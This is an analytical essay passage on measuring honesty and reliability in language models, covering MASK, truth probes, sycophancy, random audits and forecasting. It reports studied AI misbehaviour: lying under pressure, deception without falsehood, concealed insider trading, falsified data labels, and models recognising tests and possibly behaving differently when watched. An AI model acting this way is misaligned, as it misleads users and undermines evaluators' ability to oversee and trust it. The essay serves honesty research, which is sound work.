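MASK measures what a model believes by asking it neutral questions, so the measure consists of other statements by the same model. If a developer had trained the model to deny some fact in every setting, the model would also deny it in its neutral answers, and the benchmark would count the denial as an honest mistake. The same would happen if the model recognised the neutral questions as part of a test and repeated its false answer.

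Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, allow for more kinds of evidence. They accept that a model believes something if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a tool that the model has just used.
- The model says something else under pressure, but says this with high probability after the smallest change to the prompt that removes the pressure, provided no other incentive takes its place.
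- The model does well on training text that it could predict only if it had taken the fact in.

The third condition could reveal a lie that a model tells in every setting, if we know what was in its training text. But it may be hard to show that the model couldn't have predicted the text in some other way.

The first condition is the easiest to apply, because anyone can check it by reading the conversation. But a model doesn't necessarily believe the evidence in front of it. It may overlook a line in a long tool output, or trust its training over a web page, and then state a falsehood sincerely. MASK has the same problem when its prompts supply private facts, as they do in 27% of the leaderboard's examples.

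The second condition is essentially MASK's method, and it assumes that removing the pressure doesn't change the model's belief. For this reason, Hollinsworth and colleagues ask for the smallest possible change to the prompt. MASK's neutral questions differ from its pressure prompts in many ways, including the role the model is playing, so a different answer is less clear evidence of a lie.

Their definition of a knowing falsehood, like the standard definition of lying, covers statements that happen to be true, such as Ibbieta's answer to the guards.

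### Reading belief from activations

A more direct approach would be to find the belief inside the model. At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations (8,192 of them in Llama-3.3-70B). To train a probe, researchers collect the activations for many sentences labelled true or false. They fit a weight to each number so that the weighted sum is high for true sentences and low for false ones. To classify a new sentence, they calculate the same sum and check whether it is above or below a threshold.

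Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier of this kind in 2023 and found that it predicted truth better than methods that used only a model's output. Collin Burns and colleagues published a method the same year that needs no labels. It looks for a direction in the activations along which a sentence and its negation get opposite values. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then reported that a linear probe, which is a simple weighted sum of the activations, could separate true sentences from false ones.

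Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested the first two methods and found that they "fail to generalize in very basic ways". For instance, probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones. A probe that accepts both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" has presumably learned something other than truth. Later researchers explained this failure and partly repaired it, for example by training on more than forty datasets at once.

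*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such probes work on new kinds of statement. The tests covered sentences that are true by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and descriptions of ethical behaviour. Probes trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others. The probes also detected several kinds of deception from earlier tests, including cases in which a model concealed insider trading.

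Probes trained on the ordinary sentences mostly failed on sycophantic lying, reaching an AUROC of only about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. To collect examples of this lying, Ying and colleagues asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a biography of a user who had relevant expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer.

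The probes also failed when a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues reversed the labels for this test, counting true statements as lies because the user expected falsehoods. A probe that detected truth should have scored near 0, and one that detected whether the model was doing what the user expected should have scored near 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, which matches neither prediction. The labels are also questionable, since someone who is asked to play a liar and says that Paris is in France hasn't lied, even though they haven't followed the instruction.

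A single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model's activations contain both general and specialised signals of truth, and that a probe trained on one kind of sentence picks up a mixture of the two. They could predict almost exactly how well a probe would work on new cases by comparing its direction with that of a probe trained on those cases. This comparison explains past failures, but it requires labelled examples of the new kind of lie, which someone monitoring a model may not have. They warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss new forms of deception.

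Training after pretraining seems to make the problem worse. Probes trained on the ordinary sentences, without the ethical ones, scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in versions of Llama that had only been pretrained. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller one.

### Truth or belief

Researchers train most of these probes on sentences they have labelled true or false by checking the facts. A probe that learned to detect truth exactly would be useless as a test of sincerity, because comparing the model's statement with the probe's output would be the same as checking the statement against the facts. The test would count every sincere mistake as a lie, and its score would measure only reliability.

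Suppose the model's beliefs are right on 900 of 1,000 training sentences. A probe that read those beliefs perfectly would match the labels 90% of the time. If some other feature of the activations matched the labels 95% of the time, training would favour that feature, and the researchers would report a better probe. The feature might be a trace of the right answer that the model doesn't use when it answers. Tran cites work by Orgad and colleagues in which a model appeared to encode a correct answer while generating a wrong one. The wrong answer was insincere only if the model believed the encoded one, and it isn't obvious whether it did.

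For easy sentences, truth, belief and common opinion nearly always agree. "Triangles have three sides" is true, matches the model's belief, and is accepted by everyone who wrote its training text. A probe could reach nearly 100% accuracy on such sentences by detecting any of the three. Training the probe without labels doesn't solve this, because common opinion, like truth, tends to reverse when we negate a sentence.

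We can separate truth from belief by testing the probe on claims the model gets wrong. If a model's answers, given without pressure, consistently and wrongly put the poverty rate below 5%, a belief probe should mark that claim as accepted, while a truth probe should mark it as false. Testing many such claims would show whether the probe tracks belief or truth. But the test would rely on the model's behaviour as evidence of its beliefs, so the probe wouldn't be fully independent of the model's statements.

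Ying and colleagues avoid factual labels in the sycophancy data by comparing the model's second answer with its first. But a model that learns that its user has a doctorate in mathematics may have good reason to change its mind. If it does, the second answer is sincere, and a probe is right not to flag it. The success of the probe trained on everything shows that the activations differ when the model switches to the user's answer, but not that the model still believes the old one.

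Even a perfect belief probe would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, points out that work on lie detectors tends to treat deceiving and lying as the same thing. He tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive without saying anything false. The woman who had been opening the mail did the same, so a probe for statements that the speaker believes are false would not have detected her deception.

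### Whether there are beliefs to measure

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue for caution about attributing credences, or degrees of belief, to language models. They argue that researchers who report a model's confidence usually mean it literally. They think it is plausible that models have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Probes don't settle the question, because internal states can carry information about truth without being beliefs. These states could even be desires, if what the model wanted to be true happened to correlate with what was true.

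They also argue that, even if models have credences, the usual methods may not measure them. One method is to ask a model how confident it is, but its answer depends partly on chance because it is sampled. Another is to ask the same question many times. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 answers, researchers may infer that it is about 95% confident. But this frequency depends on the temperature setting, which the user chooses. A temperature of *T* raises each token's original probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they sum to 1.

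Sampling temperature affects MASK's consistency check. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 70% of the time. Three answers will then all agree about 37% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "yes" rises to about 84%, and all three agree about 61% of the time. At 0.1, they nearly always agree. The same model would therefore seem to have few stable beliefs at one temperature and many at another. MASK counts a model as not lying when it finds no stable belief, so the temperature could also change the model's honesty score.

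Keeling and Street suggest avoiding the distortion by using the temperature from training and sampling from the full range of tokens. Even then, they see no positive reason to think that the frequency of an answer matches a degree of belief. A third method is to look up the probability that the model assigns to "True" after a statement. But this is the probability that "True" is the next token, and we would need an argument to treat it as confidence about Fincher.

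These doubts don't show that models lack beliefs. In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a shorter account of their work, Levinstein and Herrmann are sceptical about the probes but reject the arguments that models can't have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise answer the objection that a model trained to predict the next word can't represent the world. The natural reply is that a training goal doesn't limit what a system learns in order to achieve it. For example, keeping track of who directed which film would help a model predict film reviews.

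*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes four standards for deciding when a representation inside a model counts as a belief. The representation should be accurate, meaning mostly right about things the model is in a position to know. It should be coherent, so that the model doesn't accept both a sentence and its negation. It should also be uniform, working the same way across subjects, and the model should use it to produce answers.

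By these standards, the signals that Ying and colleagues found are promising but incomplete. They are accurate on ordinary sentences but less uniform than one would like. To test whether a model uses these signals, Ying and colleagues shifted a small Llama model's activations along either a specialised or a general truth direction while it answered questions from SimpleQA Verified. They then measured how this changed the odds of the right answer over a wrong one. On average, the specialised directions raised these odds by about 5%, and the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The general direction may therefore be good for detecting falsehoods without the model relying on it to answer questions.

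For scoring, it may be enough that a model has a stable internal state or pattern of answers that helps predict what it will say, as Smolin and Wilder found for highly capable models. We could then measure whether its statement agrees with this state without deciding whether the state is a belief in the human sense. This is a good reply to the philosophical doubt, but it works only if the state is stable and different ways of measuring it agree.

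### Fragile beliefs and conflicting signals

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, show how a belief can look strong and still be fragile. A model might give similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which would make its belief about Oslo easier to change.

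Dies and colleagues test whether a model keeps a belief when it takes another statement as given. They define the belief's stability as the share of statements, among those the model doesn't reject, that leave the belief above a threshold. If the belief stays above the threshold for 150 of 200 such statements, its stability is 0.75. To estimate this, they trained a probe to sort statements into true, false and neither, and applied it to sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*", where *x* is the other statement and *P* is the belief. In the typical model, average stability was 0.88 for beliefs about the locations of cities and 0.71 for beliefs about the uses of medicines.

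They then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs that started with similar support, the less stable ones moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. So when a model abandons an answer under pressure, it may be hiding a firm belief, or it may have changed a fragile one. MASK's three repeated questions wouldn't reliably distinguish these cases, because a fragile belief can look consistent until something challenges it. However, the stability measure depends on probes, and it is uncertain whether probes detect belief.

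Different signals can also conflict. In the dialogues Tran studied, models changed their answers mainly when the user supplied another answer. Asking again or agreeing with the model almost never corrected a mistake. When a plausible wrong answer from the user made Qwen2.5-7B abandon a right one, the probability it gave to its own answer being true fell by about 0.85 on average. We would expect such a drop if the model had given in without being convinced, and the drop could be a useful sign of insincerity.

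Tran trained a probe on the same model's first answers to tell right answers from wrong ones, then left it unchanged for the rest of the conversation. Its results are harder to interpret. When the model repeated a mistake after the user asked again, the probe's value rose on 79 of 80 questions, although it should have risen only when the model moved to a right answer if it registered truth. On this model, the probe seems to track whether the model keeps its answer. The result held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B and had some support from Llama-3-8B, but it didn't hold on new questions for four other models.

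Tran concludes that these signals can't all be estimates of one underlying confidence, because they respond differently to the same message. A sincerity score based on one signal may therefore differ from a score based on another, and averaging them won't resolve the difference. We need an independent reason to think a particular signal follows the belief. Cases where we know how the belief came about, as in the third condition from Hollinsworth and colleagues, seem the best place to look for one.

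### Scores that share the name "honesty"

A published honesty score may not measure sincerity. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of more than 30 models for use by Dutch public bodies. GPT-5 had the highest factuality score, 0.76, and the lowest honesty score, 0.14. If the honesty score measured sincerity, these results would suggest that GPT-5 knows most of the answers but usually lies about them.

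The two scores come from different questions. For factuality, Samson and colleagues used Dutch translations of three sets of test questions, including TruthfulQA. For honesty, they wrote 530 prompts that a model can't or shouldn't simply answer. Some rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information, and others call for up-to-date facts, narrow expertise or something other than text. The honesty score is the share of prompts on which a panel of three language models judged that the model appropriately acknowledged its limits. An advisory board at the City of Amsterdam had asked for this, because its members would rather have a chatbot admit that it can't answer than produce something fluent and unreliable.

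Samson and colleagues didn't measure GPT-5's beliefs, so the gap of 0.62 isn't the share of questions on which it contradicted them. The test gives the same mark to a sincere mistake, where GPT-5 failed to notice a false premise, and to an insincere answer, where it noticed the false premise and played along. A model that said "I'm not sure" by habit could also do well on this test even when it was sure.

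The low score is still useful to a city choosing a chatbot. Two recent Mistral models showed a similar pattern, with 0.71 and 0.75 for factuality and 0.21 for honesty, while the older GPT-4o scored 0.43 for honesty. Samson and colleagues suggest that newer training may reward confident answers, but they didn't test this. They ran the models with reasoning turned off or set as low as possible, so GPT-5 might do better in its usual settings.

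GPT-4o appears in both this benchmark and the original MASK results, so we can see how much the definition matters.

| What "honesty" means | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|
| States its belief under pressure (MASK) | 21.8% |
| Doesn't contradict its belief in one run, counting evasions and missing beliefs (MASK) | 55.5% |
| Doesn't contradict its belief in any of ten runs (MASK) | 37.0% |
| Acknowledges its limits on the Dutch prompts | 43% |

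The first three figures describe the same model on the same examples. The fourth falls between two of them, but that means nothing, because a model could improve on the Dutch prompts by admitting its limits more often and still lie just as much under pressure.

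## Judging whether a reliability score will hold

Suppose an accountant enters correct figures on the pages that the auditors will read and makes up the rest. He has a perfect record with the auditors, and they won't catch him by reading more of the same pages. Someone who knew why those figures were correct would trust the other pages much less than someone who knew only his record.

A reliability score describes answers a model has already given, but people use it to predict answers the model hasn't given yet. How well it predicts them depends on why the earlier answers were right. This is the best argument against measuring reliability apart from sincerity, because a source that tells the truth only when it expects to be checked can score as well as one that always tells the truth. A sincere model's score can also be a poor predictor. If the model saw a test's answers during training,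 its score on that test won't carry over to other questions.

We therefore need to know how a source's answers would have differed in other circumstances. Philosophers trying to explain how knowledge differs from a lucky true belief have proposed two conditions that address this.

### Sensitivity and safety

Robert Nozick argued in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that a person who knows something must be tracking the truth. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) illustrates his conditions with a soldier in a tank who takes someone for a civilian. For the soldier to know this, the person must be a civilian and the soldier must believe it. It must also be true that the soldier would not believe it if the person were not a civilian (sensitivity), and that he would believe it if the person were one (adherence). A soldier who takes everyone for a civilian is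 right about every civilian he meets, but his beliefs aren't sensitive.

We can test a statement for sensitivity by asking whether the source would still have made it if it had been false. The man who tells his mother in hospital that her grandson is fine fails this test, since he would have said so anyway. Lackey's Bertha passes it after her operation, even though she is lying, because she would have said "horse" if the animal had been a horse.

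Ernest Sosa introduced the other condition, safety, in 1999. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, and Graham's safe basis for a hearer's belief is a version of this idea. According to *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (2021), Timothy Williamson considers safety necessary but not sufficient for knowledge.

One of Sosa's examples separates sensitivity from safety. Someone in a tower block drops a bag of rubbish down the chute and says that it will soon be in the basement. Her claim isn't sensitive, because she would have said the same thing if the bag had snagged. But it is safe, because bags hardly ever snag. A model that always says a certain bridge is open may be similar. We can rely on it most days, but it will be wrong on the day the bridge closes.

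Sensitivity resembles a measure discussed earlier, the share of false claims to which a model says "yes". But that share is an average over many false claims, while sensitivity concerns what the source would have said if one particular claim had been false. A tester can't change last year's poverty rate to find out, but can change the documents, the wording of the question and the rest of the conversation.

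### Changing the document or the question

Suppose a report puts the poverty rate at 11.4%, and a tester changes the figure to 13.2% before giving the report to a model. If asked for the poverty rate in the report, the model should answer 13.2%. If it still answers 11.4%, as it did with the unedited report, it was probably relying on memory, and its earlier answer was right only because the report matched what it had learned.

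Altering the facts in test documents can change how we interpret a good score. Suppose a model correctly answers questions about 95 of 100 unaltered documents. The tester then changes the relevant fact in each of those 95, and the model reports the new version in 70 cases and the old one in 25. So about a quarter of its right answers didn't depend on the documents. The model would do much worse on a company's private files, because it learned nothing about them in training.

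Rewording the question tests for something closer to safety, meaning that a right answer could not easily have been wrong. A model fails this test if it is right when we ask whether the poverty rate was above 5% but wrong when we ask whether more than one person in twenty was poor.

A tester can also ask about related facts. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned definitions of knowledge from philosophy into tests for language models. On one strict definition, a model knows a true claim only if it is confident of the claim and everything that follows from it, and accepts nothing that contradicts it. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on the claim that platypuses are mammals. Its answers were that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are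 not mammals, so by the strict definition the model didn't know that they are.

A looser definition, based on the work of J. L. Austin, asks only whether a belief usually leads to correct predictions about relevant matters. By this definition the model did know, because most mammals don't lay eggs. The looser standard seems more useful for judging a score, since few people would meet the strict one. But the tester has to decide which questions are relevant, and should do so before seeing the answers.

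Another definition comes closer to the problem of the accountant. It counts a true belief as knowledge only if the model's reason for holding it is "motivated only by truthfulness". In a survey by Fierro and colleagues, 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreed with a definition of this kind, which draws on Linda Zagzebski's work. A tester might apply it to a model by tracing an answer to reliable training text or by distinguishing recall from guessing inside the model. Fierro and colleagues describe how to test for it as an open question.

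### Confident answers under interference

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found that misleading context often changes a model's answer even when the model had answered correctly every time before. They tested Qwen3-30B, an open model of moderate size, on 995 questions it had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In their example, the model consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis after other AI agents in the conversation had agreed on Palis.

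They proposed a way to predict which answers will survive. For each fact, they wrote related questions, about eight on average, and measured how often the model got each one right. The score is the share of right answers to the original question multiplied by the geometric mean of the shares for the related questions. If a model always answers the original question correctly and gets four related ones right 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, its score is

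1 × (1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/4) ≈ 0.77.

They then took the facts that each model had always answered correctly and compared those with high and low scores. In some tests, other agents stated the wrong answer. In others, the agents only discussed a wrong candidate, for example by saying true things about Leibniz when the question was about Newton. After a single piece of interference, Qwen3-30B still answered correctly on 82% of the facts in roughly the top third by score and 71% of those in the bottom third. The gap was about 10 points in the other three models too.

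The score is therefore useful, but it doesn't identify answers that interference can't change. Asking the models to reconsider generally helped, while asking them to reason step by step before answering sometimes made them worse. These were open models with about 30 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

This method uses only the models' outputs. Xu and colleagues describe the score as a measure of belief, but someone who doubts that models have beliefs can still use it to predict which right answers are fragile, without deciding whether those answers were sincere.

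### When ordinary use includes pressure

Suppose a model answers 92% of questions correctly when the wording is neutral and 55% when the user pushes for a wrong answer. If a fifth of real questions come with such pressure, its reliability in use is

0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 55% = 84.6%.

The model would score 92% on a neutral test, but if half of real questions involved pressure, the true figure would be 73.5%. We can calculate this from the model's score under each condition and how common each condition is, without knowing whether it believes the answers it gives under pressure. A test that uses only pressure prompts, as MASK does, would give a figure that is too low.

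Sycophancy, or siding with the user against the facts, is a common example of this problem. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tests for it in two ways: the user either suggests a wrong answer or only asks whether the model is sure. But the user may also be right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a benchmark that distinguishes regressive sycophancy, when a model gives up a right answer for a wrong one, from progressive sycophancy, which is the reverse. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) compares accuracy when the user gives no opinion, a wrong one or a right one. A tester who knew how often each of these three cases occurred could weight the results as in the example above.

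Researchers have usually explained sycophancy as an attempt to win the user's approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested this explanation in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), using two versions of GPT-5.6 and two Claude 5 models. They took questions the models had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer. They told the model either that the user would see its reply or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases. The models were also more likely to follow a false claim from an apparently credible source, such as an expert, than one from the user.

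Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models treat the user's opinion as evidence and give it too much weight. If so, a model that gives in to a user may be making a sincere mistake. The experiment also somewhat supports the objection we began with, because the cause of the errors affects where we should expect them. If the models had been seeking approval, we could have trusted their answers more when the user wouldn't see them.

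The researchers also found that less sycophantic models were less likely to accept good evidence. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% of those from a credible source, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Half of the suggestions in this comparison were right, so these figures don't show which model would give more right answers.

The researchers then zeroed the 1,000 weights that seemed to contribute most to sycophancy in two small open models. The models became less sycophantic and largely kept their general abilities, but they also became less likely to accept correct information from reliable sources. Training a model to resist misleading users may therefore make it worse at using documents. The tests with altered documents and with misleading users should be run on the same version of a model, since a change that improves the result on one may worsen the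 result on the other.

### Models that recognise tests

Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, and that it mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. If the model could tell when a tester was checking for sycophancy, some of the improvement might not carry over to ordinary conversations.

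Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by giving 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asking which were which. The AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models tested from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

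These figures depend partly on where the real interactions came from, since all the models tended to judge records produced by Claude models as more like real use. Li and colleagues note that they assumed the models answered honestly when asked whether a record came from a test, and that nobody has tested this assumption. Their measure of this threat to reliability scores therefore depends on the models' sincerity. Probes don't require asking the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. But a probe might be detecting the style in which people write test questions, whether or not the model uses that information.

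A model that can recognise tests when asked may not think about them otherwise. Researchers can look for such thoughts in the reasoning a model writes before answering. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at the lower of two reasoning settings, and in 50.6% when the model reasoned for as long as it could. GPT-5.5's figure at the lower setting was 27.7%.

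In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised the tests and Apollo had little time to examine it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

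It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The same paper cites research in which reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos 5. Most of this work also concerns misbehaviour, and it doesn't show that models answer factual questions more accurately in tests. They might even do worse. If training has taught a model that tests reward guessing, it may guess at a test question that it would decline to answer for a user.

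### Random checks

A tester can check a random sample of the answers a model has already given to real users. Because the sample is chosen after the model has answered, the model couldn't have been truthful only on the sampled answers. The share of right answers in the sample therefore estimates the model's reliability in that use, whether it was sincere, sycophantic or indifferent to the truth.

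Suppose 300 such checks find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it would be smaller still at any higher rate. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no more than about 1%. More generally, if *n* checks find no errors, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from solving

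(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05

for the error rate *e*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 30 clean checks the limit is about 10%, and with 3,000 it is about 0.1%. A single error in 300 checks would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The rule depends on several assumptions:

- The tester draws the sample at random from the use that people care about.
- The errors are independent. Three hundred answers to the same question would tell us little about other questions.
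- The error rate stays the same, so the result doesn't cover the next version of the model.
- The tester fixes the number of checks in advance and doesn't stop early because the results look good.
- The checks catch every error. If they catch only 80%, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

Even when all of these hold, a model with a low overall error rate can still have a high one in a rare situation. If a model misleads users in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including such a conversation. If a rare situation is important, such as users asking about drug doses, the tester should take a separate random sample of conversations where it occurs. But someone has to think of the situation first, and random checks can't show how a model will behave in a situation that hasn't yet occurred.

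A source that knows it is being checked may be truthful because of the checks. An accountant might keep honest books while any page could be audited, then go back to inventing figures when the auditor leaves. A good result then shows only that he is reliable while the checks continue, so users have a reason to keep checking.

Developers have no real answers to sample from a new model before its release, but they can approximate them by replaying old conversations and having the new model write the next reply. OpenAI did this for Astra with 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding models, looking for misbehaviour instead of factual errors. It then paired each replay with the original and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick out the original. The judge chose the replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

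This is encouraging, but Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations. OpenAI considers the judge's results more informative than this comparison, because several different models produced the originals. But a judge's failure to spot a replay doesn't guarantee that Astra would fail too, so sampling the model's real answers is safer once it is in use.

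### Questions nobody can check yet

Random checks work only if the tester can find out the right answers. If a model gives a 60% chance that the US poverty rate will be above 12% in 2030, nobody can check the result for several years. An advantage of forecasts over ordinary test questions is that the answers can't have been in the model's training data. Testers can record many forecasts, wait for the outcomes, and calculate a Brier score. But by the time a long-range forecast resolves, the developer will probably have replaced the model, and a good record on next month's figures may not be much evidence that forecasts for the next decade are reliable. Other questions may never be resolved, such as what the poverty rate would be today if the government had not sent the stimulus payments in 2020.

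A tester can use consistency checks to find some errors without waiting for the outcome or knowing anything about the subject. If a model gives a 60% chance that the poverty rate will be above 12% and a 55% chance that it will be 12% or less, the two probabilities add up to 115%, so at least one of them must be wrong. The model would also be making a mistake if it gave a higher probability to a rate above 15% than to one above 12%.

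Another check is how a model responds to evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that models became less confident when given irrelevant evidence, which should have made no difference, and responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. One could look for the same faults in a model's answers to questions that are still open.

An answer can pass these consistency checks and still be false. A model that gives a 60% chance of a rate above 12% and a 40% chance of a lower one is consistent, and so is a model that gives 10% and 90%. The checks can expose some crude lies. Suppose a model believes that poverty fell and wages didn't rise, and it reverses every answer. It will answer no when asked whether poverty fell, but yes when asked whether poverty fell and wages rose. A model with a carefully worked-out false story would pass.

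Sincerity matters most on questions we can't check, because we have no score for them that already includes the effects of lying. Suppose two models have equally good beliefs, but one always states them and the other contradicts half of them at random. On yes-or-no questions we can check, the second model would score no better than a coin toss, whether or not anyone had measured its sincerity. Both models might look equally good for years if we couldn't check the answers.

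A tester can still look for insincerity, for example by asking for the 2030 forecast neutrally and then again on behalf of a client who wants good news. If the second answer is much more optimistic without any new evidence, the tester has reason to distrust at least one of the answers.

A sincere answer is only as accurate as the belief behind it. If the weather system that Friedl and colleagues describe is sincere, its developers will get its best estimate of the sunshine they haven't measured, but they will still have to judge whether the station reports contain enough information to make that estimate accurate.
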